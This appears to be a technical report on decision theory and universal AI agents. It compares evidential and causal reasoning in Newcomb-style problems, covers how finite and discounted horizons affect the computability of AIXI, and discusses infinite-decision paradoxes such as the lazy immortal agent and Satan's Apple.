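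All three values are zero after step $m$. Within the lifetime, the value of a history is the value of taking the action $\pi$ prescribes there. Past actions count as evidence in all three theories, including the causal one.

Causal decision theory doesn't split in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that the next percept has the same probability whether one intervenes on the whole future policy or only on the next action. Causes act forward in time, so intervening on a later action doesn't change the probability of an earlier percept.

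### What the theories recommend

Everitt and colleagues work through three problems with two decisions each.

In Newcomb with precommitment, the agent can first pay \$300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it another \$2,000 if it two-boxes. Signing makes the predictor expect one-boxing. Both evidential agents refuse, because they are going to one-box anyway and expect \$990,000 without the contract. The causal agent would two-box without the contract, and expects only \$501,000. With the contract, one-boxing becomes its best action and it gets \$700,000, so it signs and thereby acquires the disposition to one-box, which some causal decision theorists recommend acquiring.

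In **Newcomb with looking**, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, because it already knows what the box contains and its choice is no longer evidence about that. The action-evidential agent values looking at \$501,000. The policy-evidential agent values it at only \$11,000, because its plan to two-box is already evidence that the opaque box is empty. Both expect \$990,000 from one-boxing without looking, so both decline to look, even though looking is free. The causal agent two-boxes either way and doesn't care whether it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

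The two evidential theories lead to different choices in the third problem, **sequential toxoplasmosis**. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that lowers its utility by 10 units. It can give up 4 units to have a doctor remove the parasite. If it doesn't, it may meet a kitten, and petting the kitten is worth 1 unit. A healthy agent always meets the kitten and pets it with probability 0.2, while an infected one meets it with probability 0.2 and then pets it with probability 0.8. Petting is therefore evidence of infection, and neither evidential agent would pet the kitten.

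An action-evidential agent that skips the doctor has a 40% chance of falling sick without meeting a kitten. If it does meet one and leaves it alone, the chance of infection is 1 in 21. The total comes to

$$\tfrac25(-10)+\tfrac35\left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right)\approx-4.3,$$

so paying 4 for the doctor is slightly better. The policy-evidential agent takes into account from the start that it would not pet a kitten. This lowers the chance of falling sick without meeting one from 2/5 to 10/31, and the value of skipping the doctor rises to about −3.5. So it doesn't go. The causal agent would pet the kitten, values skipping the doctor at −4.4, and goes.

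| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with precommitment | refuse, one-box | refuse, one-box | sign, one-box |
| Newcomb with looking | don't look, one-box | don't look, one-box | indifferent to looking, two-box |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | see the doctor | skip the doctor, don't pet | see the doctor |

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its agents obtain. The causal agent does worse in the Newcomb problems and the evidential agents do worse in the toxoplasmosis problems, so they conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

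The policy-evidential result depends on the probabilities the model assigns to an action that has no effect. An agent that has fallen sick without meeting a kitten still has to take a second action, and the model gives each option a probability of one half. The planned policy includes this action, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls sick early. If the model made the planned action more than about 62% likely, the same calculation would favour the doctor.

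Everitt and colleagues consider a related worry, that a policy-evidential agent could plan to do something improbable if it rains, to make rain less likely. They reply that such plans usually aren't time consistent, because once it rains, the improbable action usually isn't the best one. But this reply doesn't cover steps at which the agent is indifferent, like the sick agent's second action. At such a step, the agent can plan whichever option has the lower probability under its model, which makes skipping the doctor look better.

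### Policies with probability zero

The conditional probability of $A$ given $B$ is the probability of both divided by the probability of $B$, so it is undefined if $B$ has probability zero. The policy-evidential agent conditions on a long run of its own actions, and each uncertain action makes the run less probable. If the model never gives the planned action a probability above 0.99, following the plan for 1,000 steps has a probability below 0.00005, and following it forever has probability zero. Everitt and colleagues give this as the reason for conditioning only on actions within the agent's lifetime.

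They say that policies with an infinite lifetime "typically" have probability zero, because there are exceptions. Suppose an agent that has followed the policy so far has a 1/2 chance of departing from it at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. The agent then follows the policy forever with a probability of about 29%. For this probability to be above zero, the model's predictions of the agent's actions have to become confident quickly enough that the chances of departing have a finite sum.

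The last step also lets the policy-evidential agent work out its later choices first, by backward induction. It needs to know those choices to evaluate an action now, since its later actions are part of the evidence. It can't simply choose the policy that looks best at the outset, because it may not follow that policy later. In Newcomb with looking, for example, "look, then one-box whatever you see" has a policy-evidential value of \$990,000, as high as any other policy's, but the agent would abandon it after looking.

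### Replacing the last step with a discount

Lattimore and Hutter object that a fixed lifetime makes it impossible to analyse how an agent behaves in the long run. For the action-evidential and causal theories, removing it is easy. Both theories give a probability for the next percept that depends only on the history and the next action. Write this probability as $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. It equals $\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ in the action-evidential theory and $\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t},\mathrm{do}(a_t))$ in the causal one. Then $\nu$ is an ordinary environment, and with weights $\gamma_i$ that have a finite sum, the value is

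$$V(h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(e_t)+V(h_{<t}a_te_t)\big].$$

As in other discounted problems with these weights, an optimal policy exists and is time consistent.

The recommendations in the three problems mostly stay the same when discounting replaces the final date. In Newcomb with precommitment, the agent pays for the contract one step before it opens the boxes, so a causal agent signs only if its discount factor is above about 0.6. At every discount factor, the action-evidential agent refuses to sign and, in the toxoplasmosis problem, sees the doctor.

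*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in later work on universal agents, studying agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts. Meulemans and colleagues use the action-evidential theory with geometric discounting, and obtain the optimal policy as a limit of planning over longer and longer finite horizons. They chose this theory partly because it lets similar agents cooperate, and partly because current AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. They require the model to give every finite history positive probability, and including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. This condition doesn't give an infinite policy positive probability, but the action-evidential theory never conditions on one. They set the policy-evidential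 theory aside because they considered it hard to formalize in their setting.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define a similar agent called joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI. They write the definition with a last step $m$ and note that discounting extends it to infinite horizons. They concede that the rule is arguably short-sighted, because the agent doesn't condition on the decisions it intends to make later. They say an earlier attempt to include those decisions fails to meet the conditions for an environment.

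### Evidence that does not fade

Discounting reduces the weight of distant utility but not the amount of evidence a distant action provides. The following example, invented for this report, shows that the policy-evidential value can therefore fail to have a limit as $m$ grows.

A hidden state $s$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at each step the agent plays $a$ or $b$. Under the model, if $s=1$, the agent plays $a$ with probability 2/3 at odd steps and 1/3 at even steps. If $s=0$, these probabilities are reversed. At step 1, $a$ yields a reward of 1 if $s=1$ and 0 if $s=0$, while $b$ yields 0.6 in either state. At every later step, $a$ yields 0.001 and $b$ yields 0.

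The agent will play $a$ at every later step, since that earns an extra 0.001 whatever $s$ is. If it also plays $a$ at step 1, its policy is "always $a$". Playing $a$ at an odd step doubles the odds that $s=1$, and playing $a$ at an even step halves them. Conditioning on "always $a$" up to step $m$ therefore gives

$$P(s=1\mid\text{always }a\text{ up to }m)=\begin{cases}2/3 & \text{if } m \text{ is odd},\\ 1/2 & \text{if } m \text{ is even}.\end{cases}$$

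With a lifetime of 1,001 steps, the agent values $a$ at about 0.67 at step 1 and plays it. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it values $a$ at 0.5 and plays $b$ for the certain 0.6. The later payments are the same in both cases and cancel out. The choice keeps switching as the lifetime $m$ grows, so the finite-horizon policies have no limit. The action-evidential agent plays $a$ for every $m$, because it conditions only on its first action and gets 2/3. The causal agent keeps the probability at 1/2 and plays $b$ for every $m$.

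If we discount the payments, the 0.001 at step 1,000 becomes negligible, but the agent still plans to collect it, and the planned action still halves the odds that $s=1$.

With a different pattern of payments, the value does converge, but to a strange answer. Suppose the small later payments go to $a$ at odd steps and to $b$ at even steps. Every planned action now doubles the odds that $s=1$, so after $m$ steps the odds are $2^m$ to 1. The probability that $s=1$ is 2/3 for a lifetime of one step, 0.97 for five and 0.999 for ten. If the certain payment for $b$ at step 1 is 0.95, an agent with a lifetime of four steps takes it, and an agent with a lifetime of five or more gambles on $s=1$. The extra steps add only payments of 0.001, but they make the agent almost certain that $s=1$, which started with a probability of one half.

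The agent's reasoning has some merit, since according to its model, an agent that alternates between $a$ and $b$ in this way for ten steps almost always has $s=1$. But this agent knows that it will alternate because it wants the small payments, and it would collect them in either state. The model leaves this out because it has to treat the agent's actions as uncertain and dependent on $s$. The same objection applies to evidential reasoning about a single action, but there the error is limited to one piece of evidence, while each planned action in a policy adds another.

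The probabilities can fail to settle down despite a standard theorem in probability theory. The theorem implies that, if actions and percepts are drawn at random from the agent's own model, the probability of $s=1$ given the history converges with probability 1. In the example, it converges to 0 or 1, whichever is the true state. But the theorem allows exceptions that have total probability zero, and "always $a$" is one of them. The agent chooses its policy for the payments instead of drawing it from the model, so it can easily choose an exception.

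Wyeth and Hutter find a similar problem in learning. They consider an environment where each percept copies the agent's last action, and prove that for some sequence of actions, the total probability joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. They don't know whether the agent would choose such a sequence. Their result concerns an action-evidential agent, so being able to define the value without a last step doesn't guarantee that the agent learns.

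The example also shows why the replacement used for the other two theories doesn't work for the policy-evidential theory. After playing $a$ at step 1, the agent gives $s=1$ a probability of 1/2 if it plans to play $a$ next and 4/5 if it plans to play $b$ next, but in an ordinary environment the probability of the current percept can't depend on the next action. The existence proofs for discounted problems also assume that distant choices have little effect on present value, which is false here.

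### Possible repairs

We could define the policy-evidential value as the limit for $m\to\infty$ where that limit exists. It exists for the alternating policy, where it gives a strange answer, but not for "always $a$". Averaging over values of $m$ would give "always $a$" a probability of $7/12\approx0.58$ for $s=1$, but this average isn't the agent's belief given any event.

A safer option is to discount utility over an infinite future but stop counting planned actions as evidence after some step $N$. The agent can solve the problem after step $N$ as an ordinary discounted action-evidential problem, then work backward from $N$ with the policy-evidential formula. This is well defined as long as every action has positive probability in the model. But $N$ is a new final date, and in the example the agent's first choice depends on whether $N$ is odd or even. This option makes most sense if $N$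 is already part of the problem. For instance, if every action after step $N$ is a fair coin toss in the model, those actions cancel out of the conditional probability, and every cutoff $m\ge N$ gives the same beliefs up to step $N$.

A random lifetime is another candidate, since Lattimore and Hutter interpret geometric discounting as a constant chance of dying. The agent could condition on following its policy until it dies, which has positive probability. With $\gamma=0.95$, conditioning on "plays $a$ until death" gives $s=1$ a probability of about 0.617. But it also makes the agent expect to die sooner, because the agent is much more likely to match a policy for one step than for twenty. The probability that the first step is the last rises from 5% to 56%, and the expected lifetime falls from 20 steps to 1.8.

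To avoid this, the agent could compute the probability of $s=1$ separately for each possible lifetime and average the results using the original chances of dying. This gives about 0.585. The certain payment of 0.6 lies between the two probabilities, so whether the agent gambles depends on which method it uses.

Giving policies positive probability avoids the division by zero. Suppose that in each state there is a 1% chance that the agent is of a type that always plays $a$. Conditioning on "always $a$" up to $m$ then gives $s=1$ a probability of 0.66 for $m=1$ and 0.56 for $m=7$, and by $m=15$ it is within 0.001 of one half. The oscillation dies out because almost all agents that play $a$ for long enough are of the added type. But the limit now depends entirely on how common that type is in each state. If it were twice as common when $s=1$, the limit would be 2/3, and the agent would gamble.

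This approach also can't cover every policy. Different infinite action sequences are mutually exclusive, so only countably many can have positive probability. The universal mixture Wyeth and Hutter use pairs every computable policy with every computable environment, but joint AIXI's own policy isn't computable. Meulemans and colleagues construct larger hypothesis classes that contain their agents. Neither paper applies its mixture to the policy-evidential theory, so whether such a mixture would give sensible values there is untested.

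The remaining possibility is to evaluate policies without inferring anything from a long run of actions. Some recent work on learning agents has moved toward this for other reasons. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a result by Bell and colleagues that agents that learn the values of single actions may never converge to the best policy when the environment responds to their policy, as Newcomb's predictor does. The 2026 paper implements an alternative only for stateless problems with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't test what happens over an unlimited future.

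*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a separate variable for the agent's decision rule to a causal model of the problem. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction then depends on the rule and is also correlated with the action. If we used such a variable for infinite policies, the model would directly specify what each policy implies about the world, and the agent would not have to divide by the probability of an endless run of actions. In the example above, we would have to specify how $s$ is related to the rule "always $a$", since the probabilities of single actions would no longer determine this relation.

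MacDermott and colleagues use the new variable to define functional decision theory, in which the agent intervenes on its decision rule and ignores its observations when choosing that rule. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million dollars, causal and evidential agents take both boxes, while a functional agent takes only one. MacDermott and colleagues consider only problems with a single decision, so nobody has yet shown in their framework how to choose a decision rule for an agent that acts forever.

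## Whether a finite horizon makes an ideal agent easier to compute

A finite horizon gives backward induction a last step to start from, which might make optimal policies easier to compute. Whether it does depends on what the agent knows about its environment and how exact the answer has to be. For AIXI, it also depends on how we define value when an environment might end.

### Known environments

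In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding an optimal policy for a Markov decision process is P-complete whether the horizon is finite, infinite with discounted rewards, or infinite with rewards averaged over the long run, so by this measure the choice of horizon makes no difference. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, and running many processors in parallel most likely doesn't speed up their solution much.

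But the result for finite horizons assumes that the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the process. A horizon of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but backward induction needs a million rounds, and each extra digit doubles that number. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, proved that when the horizon is written in binary, deciding whether an action is optimal at the first step is EXPTIME-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so this one has none either. The discounted problem with an infinite horizon stays in P, so a long finite horizon can be harder than an infinite one.

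The discounted problem is easier because it has a stationary optimal policy, whereas with a finite horizon the best action may change with the number of steps left in a very complicated pattern. Balaji and colleagues show that backward induction, which repeatedly takes maxima and weighted sums, can simulate any computation of exponential length if it runs for enough steps. The numbers also get longer, because a value that halves at every step needs another binary digit each time.

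This hardness concerns exact solutions. Tseng's earlier paper *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H* shows that the time needed to find an ε-optimal solution grows only with the logarithms of the horizon and of $1/\varepsilon$. His method takes polynomial time if the discount factor stays a fixed distance below 1.

A finite horizon helps more when the agent can't observe the state directly. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent receives only clues about the current state and may need its whole history to choose well. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite problem is PSPACE-complete, again for horizons at most polynomial in the size of the process. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Backward induction can stay within this limit by working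 through the tree of histories one branch at a time and reusing the memory, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the horizon. If the agent gets no observations at all, the problem is NP-complete, since a policy is then only a list of actions and a program can quickly check how good a proposed list is.

When the horizon is written in binary, the partially observed problem is at least as hard as the fully observed one, because the fully observed problem is a special case of it. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) classify many combinations of policy type and description in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, and the hardest combinations need exponential memory.

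Without a last step, the partially observed problem is undecidable. No program can tell, for every such process and every number $c$, whether some policy has a value above $c$. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk cite this result for both discounted and average reward in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, and prove that the problem becomes NP-complete if we allow only stationary policies.

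With discounting, the undecidability again concerns only exact answers. A program can compute the best attainable value to any accuracy by ignoring everything after a sufficiently distant step. A program that compares this value with $c$ fails to answer only when the two are equal, because it keeps computing more digits without ever ruling out that the value is slightly higher.

### Degrees of uncomputability

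AIXI doesn't know its environment, and no program can compute its policy, whether the horizon is finite or infinite. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this by contradiction. If a program could compute the policy, another program could use it to generate an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows AIXI's policy, and 1 at every step after the first departure. AIXI gives this environment some positive weight $w$. As AIXI follows its own policy and keeps receiving 0, the value it expects from continuing eventually falls below $w$. But departing is worth at least $w$, because in that environment it would bring a reward of 1 at every later step. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, which is impossible. With a fixed lifetime, the same argument works if the last step comes late enough.

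To compare the two horizons, Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by how far they are from being computable:

- **Δ1 (computable).** A program gives the right answer and stops.
- **Σ1.** A program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". An example is whether a given program ever stops, since we can run it and wait.
- **Δ2 (limit computable).** A program makes a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though in general nobody can tell when it has settled. For the question of whether a program stops, we can guess "no" until it does and then switch to "yes". If the answer is a number, the guesses converge to it.
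- **Π2.** These questions ask whether, for every $n$, there is some $k$ with a property that a program can check. An example is whether a program goes on printing symbols forever. We could guess "yes" whenever it prints and "no" when it has been silent for a while, but the guesses might never settle.
- **Δ3.** The guesses settle if we can also consult an oracle, an imaginary device that tells us whether any given program stops. Δ4 needs a more powerful oracle.

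Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be limit computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer couldn't approximate it and it would be no use as a guide to practical research.

### A fixed lifetime against a discount

If the environment is known and computable, and never stops producing percepts, an ε-optimal policy is computable with either a finite horizon or an infinite discounted one. With discounting, the program needs to look ahead only until less than $\varepsilon/2$ of the total discount weight remains, which takes 104 steps for $\gamma=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

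Finding an exactly optimal policy is one level harder because of ties. A program that computes two values to more and more digits can't confirm that they are equal, so it can only choose a default action and switch if a difference appears. This makes the policy limit computable. Leike and Hutter consider checking for exact ties a waste of resources. They also show that the tolerance $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards zero as the agent ages without making the policy harder to compute.

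For any single lifetime $m$, AIXI's optimal policy is computable. Only finitely many histories matter, so the policy is a finite table, and some program contains that table, even if nobody knows which program it is. To make the question nontrivial, Leike and Hutter ask for one program that takes $m$ as an input and works for every lifetime.

They then compare the horizons under two definitions of value, called iterative and recursive. The table gives the levels they prove to be sufficient.

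| Agent | Horizon | ε-optimal policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment | either | Δ1 | Δ2 |
| AIXI, iterative value | fixed lifetime | Δ2 | Δ3 |
| AIXI, iterative value | discounted, infinite | Δ3 | Δ4 |
| AIXI, recursive value | either | Δ2 | Δ3 |

Under the older, iterative definition of the value function, ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable if the agent has a fixed lifetime, but one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy if it has a discounted infinite horizon. A fixed lifetime doesn't have this advantage under the recursive definition.

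### Environments that end

The two definitions differ only if the environment can stop producing percepts. AIXI has to consider such environments because some programs in its mixture run forever without printing the next percept, and no program can identify them all.

Let $\nu(e_{1:k})$ be the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_k$ in response to the policy's actions. Leaving out a constant factor, the two values at the first step are

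$$V^{\text{iter}}=\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\nu(e_{1:m})\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma_k r_k,\qquad V^{\text{rec}}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:k}}\nu(e_{1:k})\,\gamma_k r_k .$$

The recursive definition multiplies each reward by the probability that the history lasts until that reward arrives. The iterative definition instead multiplies each reward by the probability that the history lasts until step $m$, then takes the limit as $m$ goes to infinity. In effect, the agent counts only the rewards in histories that never end. The iterative definition naturally extends game-tree search, which adds up the results at the ends of the branches. That method works in a game where every branch reaches the end.

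Leike and Hutter give an example in which the iterative definition of value makes an agent choose the worse action. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward and then nothing, but the environment continues forever. The first action yields more reward, but its iterative value is 0, so the agent takes the second.

A fixed lifetime makes this mistaken value easier to compute but doesn't correct it. With a lifetime of two steps or more, the agent still gives the first action an iterative value of 0, because the environment ends before the agent's last step.

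The following choice, adapted from their proofs, shows why. One action gives a reward of ½ at every step forever. The other gives a reward of 1 each time some program $p$ prints another symbol, and if $p$ never prints the next symbol, the environment produces no further percepts.

- With the iterative definition and a discounted infinite horizon, the second action is worth 1 if $p$ prints forever and 0 otherwise. To choose, the agent has to answer a Π2 question.
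- With the iterative definition and 1,000 steps of life left, the agent should take the second action exactly when $p$ prints at least 1,000 symbols. This is a Σ1 question, because we can run $p$ and count.
- With the recursive definition and $\gamma=0.95$, the agent should take the second action exactly when $p$ prints at least 14 symbols, since the first 14 steps carry just over half of the total weight. This is also a Σ1 question.

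Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture in which an environment of this kind has weight one half. The agent's choice then changes its expected value by at least ⅛, so any policy that is optimal to within 1/9 has to answer the question correctly. So for some choices of the universal machine that defines the weights, even ε-optimal AIXI is not limit computable under the iterative definition with discounting. It is an open question whether this holds for every universal machine.

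The general proof for the recursive definition relies on sums that can only grow. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the recursive value, and running the programs in the mixture for longer can only raise the estimated probabilities. A program can therefore approximate the expected reward from below. The value after a given history is this expected reward divided by the probability of that history, which can also be approximated from below, so the quotient is limit computable. The iterative value, however, can fall as $m$ grows, because if an environment ends later, the rewards it gave earlier no longer count.

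In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) rewrote their results with the recursive definition, which they call "arguably the correct one", and no longer needed separate results for finite and infinite horizons.

A finite horizon still allows a stronger computability result for agents that seek information instead of reward. Leike and Hutter show that ε-optimal versions of these agents are limit computable with a finite horizon, but with discounting and no last step, they can generally show only Δ3. The argument from growing sums fails because an event's contribution to entropy, a measure of uncertainty, can shrink as its probability rises towards 1. They don't prove that the infinite version is harder, so a better proof might remove this difference too.

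Even when they look only one step ahead, these agents can misjudge actions if the percept probabilities sum to less than 1. Suppose an agent considers two environments equally likely. After one action, each environment has a 10% chance of producing a percept, and the percept reveals which environment it is. After the other action, each has a 50% chance of producing the same uninformative percept. The entropy formula gives the informative action 0.43 and the uninformative one 0.5, because it treats the chance that nothing happens as a source of information. Leike and Hutter avoid this by rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

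### Missing probability as death or ignorance

The recursive definition treats an ending as the agent's death, after which it collects nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter question this reading in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, because a program that stops making predictions may mean only that one of the agent's hypotheses is incomplete. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death.

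When utility depends on whole histories instead of a sum of rewards, we have to interpret the missing probability as either death or ignorance. If it represents death, every history that ends needs a utility, and the agent maximizes the ordinary expectation over finite and infinite histories. If it represents ignorance, only infinite histories need a utility, but the agent doesn't know which continuations the missing probability belongs to. Wyeth and Hutter therefore evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over all the ways of distributing the missing probability. This is equivalent to the Choquet integral, which extends the expectation to non-additive probabilities.

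They illustrate the issue with an environment in which a cautious action always pays 1 and a risky action pays 2 or ends the interaction, each with probability ½. Step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always acting cautiously is worth

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\ldots=1 .$$

Always taking the risk pays 2 at step $t$ only if the agent gets that far, which has probability $2^{-t}$. On the death reading, the policy is worth

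$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\ldots\right)=\tfrac23 ,$$

so the agent should be cautious.

On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst continuation that the list of possible rewards allows. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst case after an ending is a reward of 1 at every later step. If the risky policy has collected $k$ rewards when the predictions stop, its utility is at least $2(1-2^{-k})+2^{-k}=2-2^{-k}$. This happens with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$, which gives

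$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}2^{-(k+1)}\left(2-2^{-k}\right)=\tfrac43 .$$

Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value is higher than under the death interpretation, but their formula also reverses the ranking, so the agent should take the risk. If we add 0 to the list of possible rewards, the worst continuation gives no reward and the value drops back to ⅔, so a reward that no action ever yields can change the agent's choice.

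Other treatments of missing probability give different values. Under the iterative definition, the risky policy is worth 0 because the chance of surviving forever is zero. Rescaling the probabilities at each step removes the chance of an ending, so the policy is worth 2.

A fixed lifetime doesn't determine whether to interpret endings as death or as ignorance. With two undiscounted steps, the cautious policy has a value of 2, while the risky policy has a value of 1.5 if endings mean death and 2.75 if they mean ignorance.

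The ignorance reading has an advantage in computability. Suppose utility is never negative, a program can approximate it from below, and a long enough initial stretch of any history almost determines it. The last condition excludes utilities that depend on the infinite tail of a history. Wyeth and Hutter prove that under these conditions a program can approximate the optimal value at the start from below, even when the history has no last step. Every initial stretch guarantees some minimum utility, and this minimum can only rise as the history gets longer.

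On the death reading, this can fail, for example when rewards can be negative. The total at death is then not a guaranteed minimum, because later rewards could have lowered it. If rewards are never positive and 0 is possible, a program can approximate the value from above but typically not from below. Both readings give the recursive value when rewards are never negative and 0 is possible.

Approximation from below is a stronger property than limit computability, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that it doesn't directly improve Leike and Hutter's result, which requires only limit computability. They also don't treat it as a sufficient reason to adopt their rule, since not knowing how a history continues doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

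## What goes wrong when the final date is moved to infinity

A model with a fixed lifetime $m$ seems to need only one change to cover an agent that never stops, which is to let $m$ go to infinity. This can go wrong in four separate ways:

- **The total diverges.** Infinite totals can't rank policies, which is why most models discount or average utility.
- **The average ignores any finite stretch.** However long the agent has already behaved badly, its long-run average gives it no reason to start behaving well now.
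- **The optimal action doesn't settle.** In some problems the best first action keeps changing as $m$ grows, for instance between odd and even $m$.
- **The optimal action settles, but the limit policy is bad.** At every step, all sufficiently long lifetimes call for the same action, yet an agent that takes these actions does terribly.

The last failure is the easiest to miss, because the calculation appears to work at every step.

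### The lazy immortal agent

Hutter illustrates the problem with an example he labels "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for $s$ consecutive days can then take $s^2$ days of holiday. Each day of work gives a reward of 0, and each day of holiday gives a reward of 1.

Suppose the agent lives for $m=s+s^2$ days. The best policy is to work for the first $s$ days and rest for the other $s^2$. With $m=110$, the agent works 10 days and collects 100. With $m=10{,}100$, it works 100 days and collects 10,000. If it instead repeatedly works two days and takes four off, it collects only two thirds of $m$, or about 6,700 in 10,100 days.

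On day 50, an agent with a lifetime of 110 days is already on holiday, while one with a lifetime of 2,550 days or more is still working, because $50+50^2=2{,}550$. In general, the agent works on day $k$ whenever its lifetime $m$ is at least $k+k^2$. For any given day, work is therefore the optimal action once $m$ is large enough. The limit policy as $m$ grows is to work every day, which earns 0.

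This failure cannot be predicted from the finite-lifetime policies. The agent spends 91% of its life on holiday when $m=110$ and 99% when $m=10{,}100$, so its average reward approaches 1 as $m$ grows, but the limit policy's average reward is 0.

An immortal agent could do better by working one day and resting one, then working two days and resting four, then working three days and resting nine, and so on. After ten rounds it has rested on 87.5% of days, and after a hundred rounds on 98.5%. Its long-run average is 1, the highest possible. So a good policy for an unlimited future exists in this example, but copying the finite-lifetime policies doesn't produce it.

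A fixed discount also prevents endless work. With $\gamma=0.95$, the best policy is to work five days, take 25 off and repeat. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is to work 11 days and take 121 off. But the first stretch of work grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so letting $\gamma$ go to 1 gives the same limit policy as letting $m$ go to infinity. Hutter warns in his 2006 paper that the limit policy for $\gamma\to1$ can perform very poorly.

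AIXI probably fails in this environment too. Hutter expects it to experiment for a while, work out the rule and then behave like an agent that had always known it. He writes that this is exactly what we want for a finite lifetime. He attributes the failure to the environment being "highly nonlocal in time", since there is no limit to how long a reward can lag behind the work that earned it.

### A limit action that always exists

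Hutter also proposes a definition of the limit action that never fails for lack of convergence. Let $a_k^{(m)}$ be the action that an agent with lifetime $m$ takes at step $k$, after a given history. His agent may take any action in the set

$$\mathcal A_k^{(\infty)}=\bigcap_{m\ge k}\left\{a_k^{(m)},\,a_k^{(m+1)},\,a_k^{(m+2)},\ldots\right\}.$$

An action belongs to this set if it is optimal for infinitely many lifetimes $m$. If there are finitely many actions, the set contains at least one. It contains two if the optimal action keeps alternating between them as $m$ grows, and only one if the optimal action eventually stays the same.

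This always gives the agent something to do, even when the optimal action doesn't settle. It doesn't help the lazy agent, because that agent's optimal action does settle, and the set contains only "work" on every day.

The definition fails here because it applies to each day separately. Working on day 50 is optimal for a lifetime of at least 2,550 days, and working on day 1,000 is optimal for a lifetime of at least 1,001,000 days. No single lifetime makes working optimal on every day, even though working on any given day is optimal if the lifetime is long enough.

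### Wine, bargains and apples

Philosophers have found the same difficulty without starting from finite lifetimes. In 1983 John Pollock asked when we should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Whatever year we choose, the next would be better, but never opening the bottle is worst of all. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle.

The one-off reward of $(k-1)/k$ has this structure, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses a version of it as an example of a utility function with no optimal policy. The wine problem has no optimal policy because we can improve on any policy that opens the bottle by opening it later. In the lazy agent's problem, some policy does achieve the highest possible average, but taking the limit does not produce it.

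*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a bargain that resembles the lazy agent's. Donald has arrived in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he is about to leave Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first stays another day, and repeats this offer every evening. Donald always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

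If God made only 100 offers, Donald would be right to accept them all, since he would get 200 days in Heaven for 100 in Hell. Unlike the lazy agent, he goes wrong without considering any distant date. He only compares one day in Hell with two in Heaven. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that his mistake is to evaluate each offer without asking which later offers he will accept.

Their next case, Satan's Apple, shows that an agent can avoid this mistake and still do badly. In the numerical version in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, and each piece gives her utility equal to its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10 units of utility.

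Eve takes her other choices into account when she decides about each piece. If she is going to take infinitely many others, refusing this one won't spare her the penalty of 10. If she is going to take only finitely many, taking this one won't trigger it. Either way she gains by taking the piece, so she takes every piece and ends up with $1-10=-9$. She would have had 0 if she had refused them all, and almost 1 if she had stopped after the first million.

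With any finite number of pieces on offer, Eve should take them all, so her ruinous policy is again the limit of policies that are optimal for finite problems. This difficulty requires only an endless series of decisions, not a long life. In Meacham's version, each offer comes twice as quickly as the one before, and the whole series is over within two minutes.

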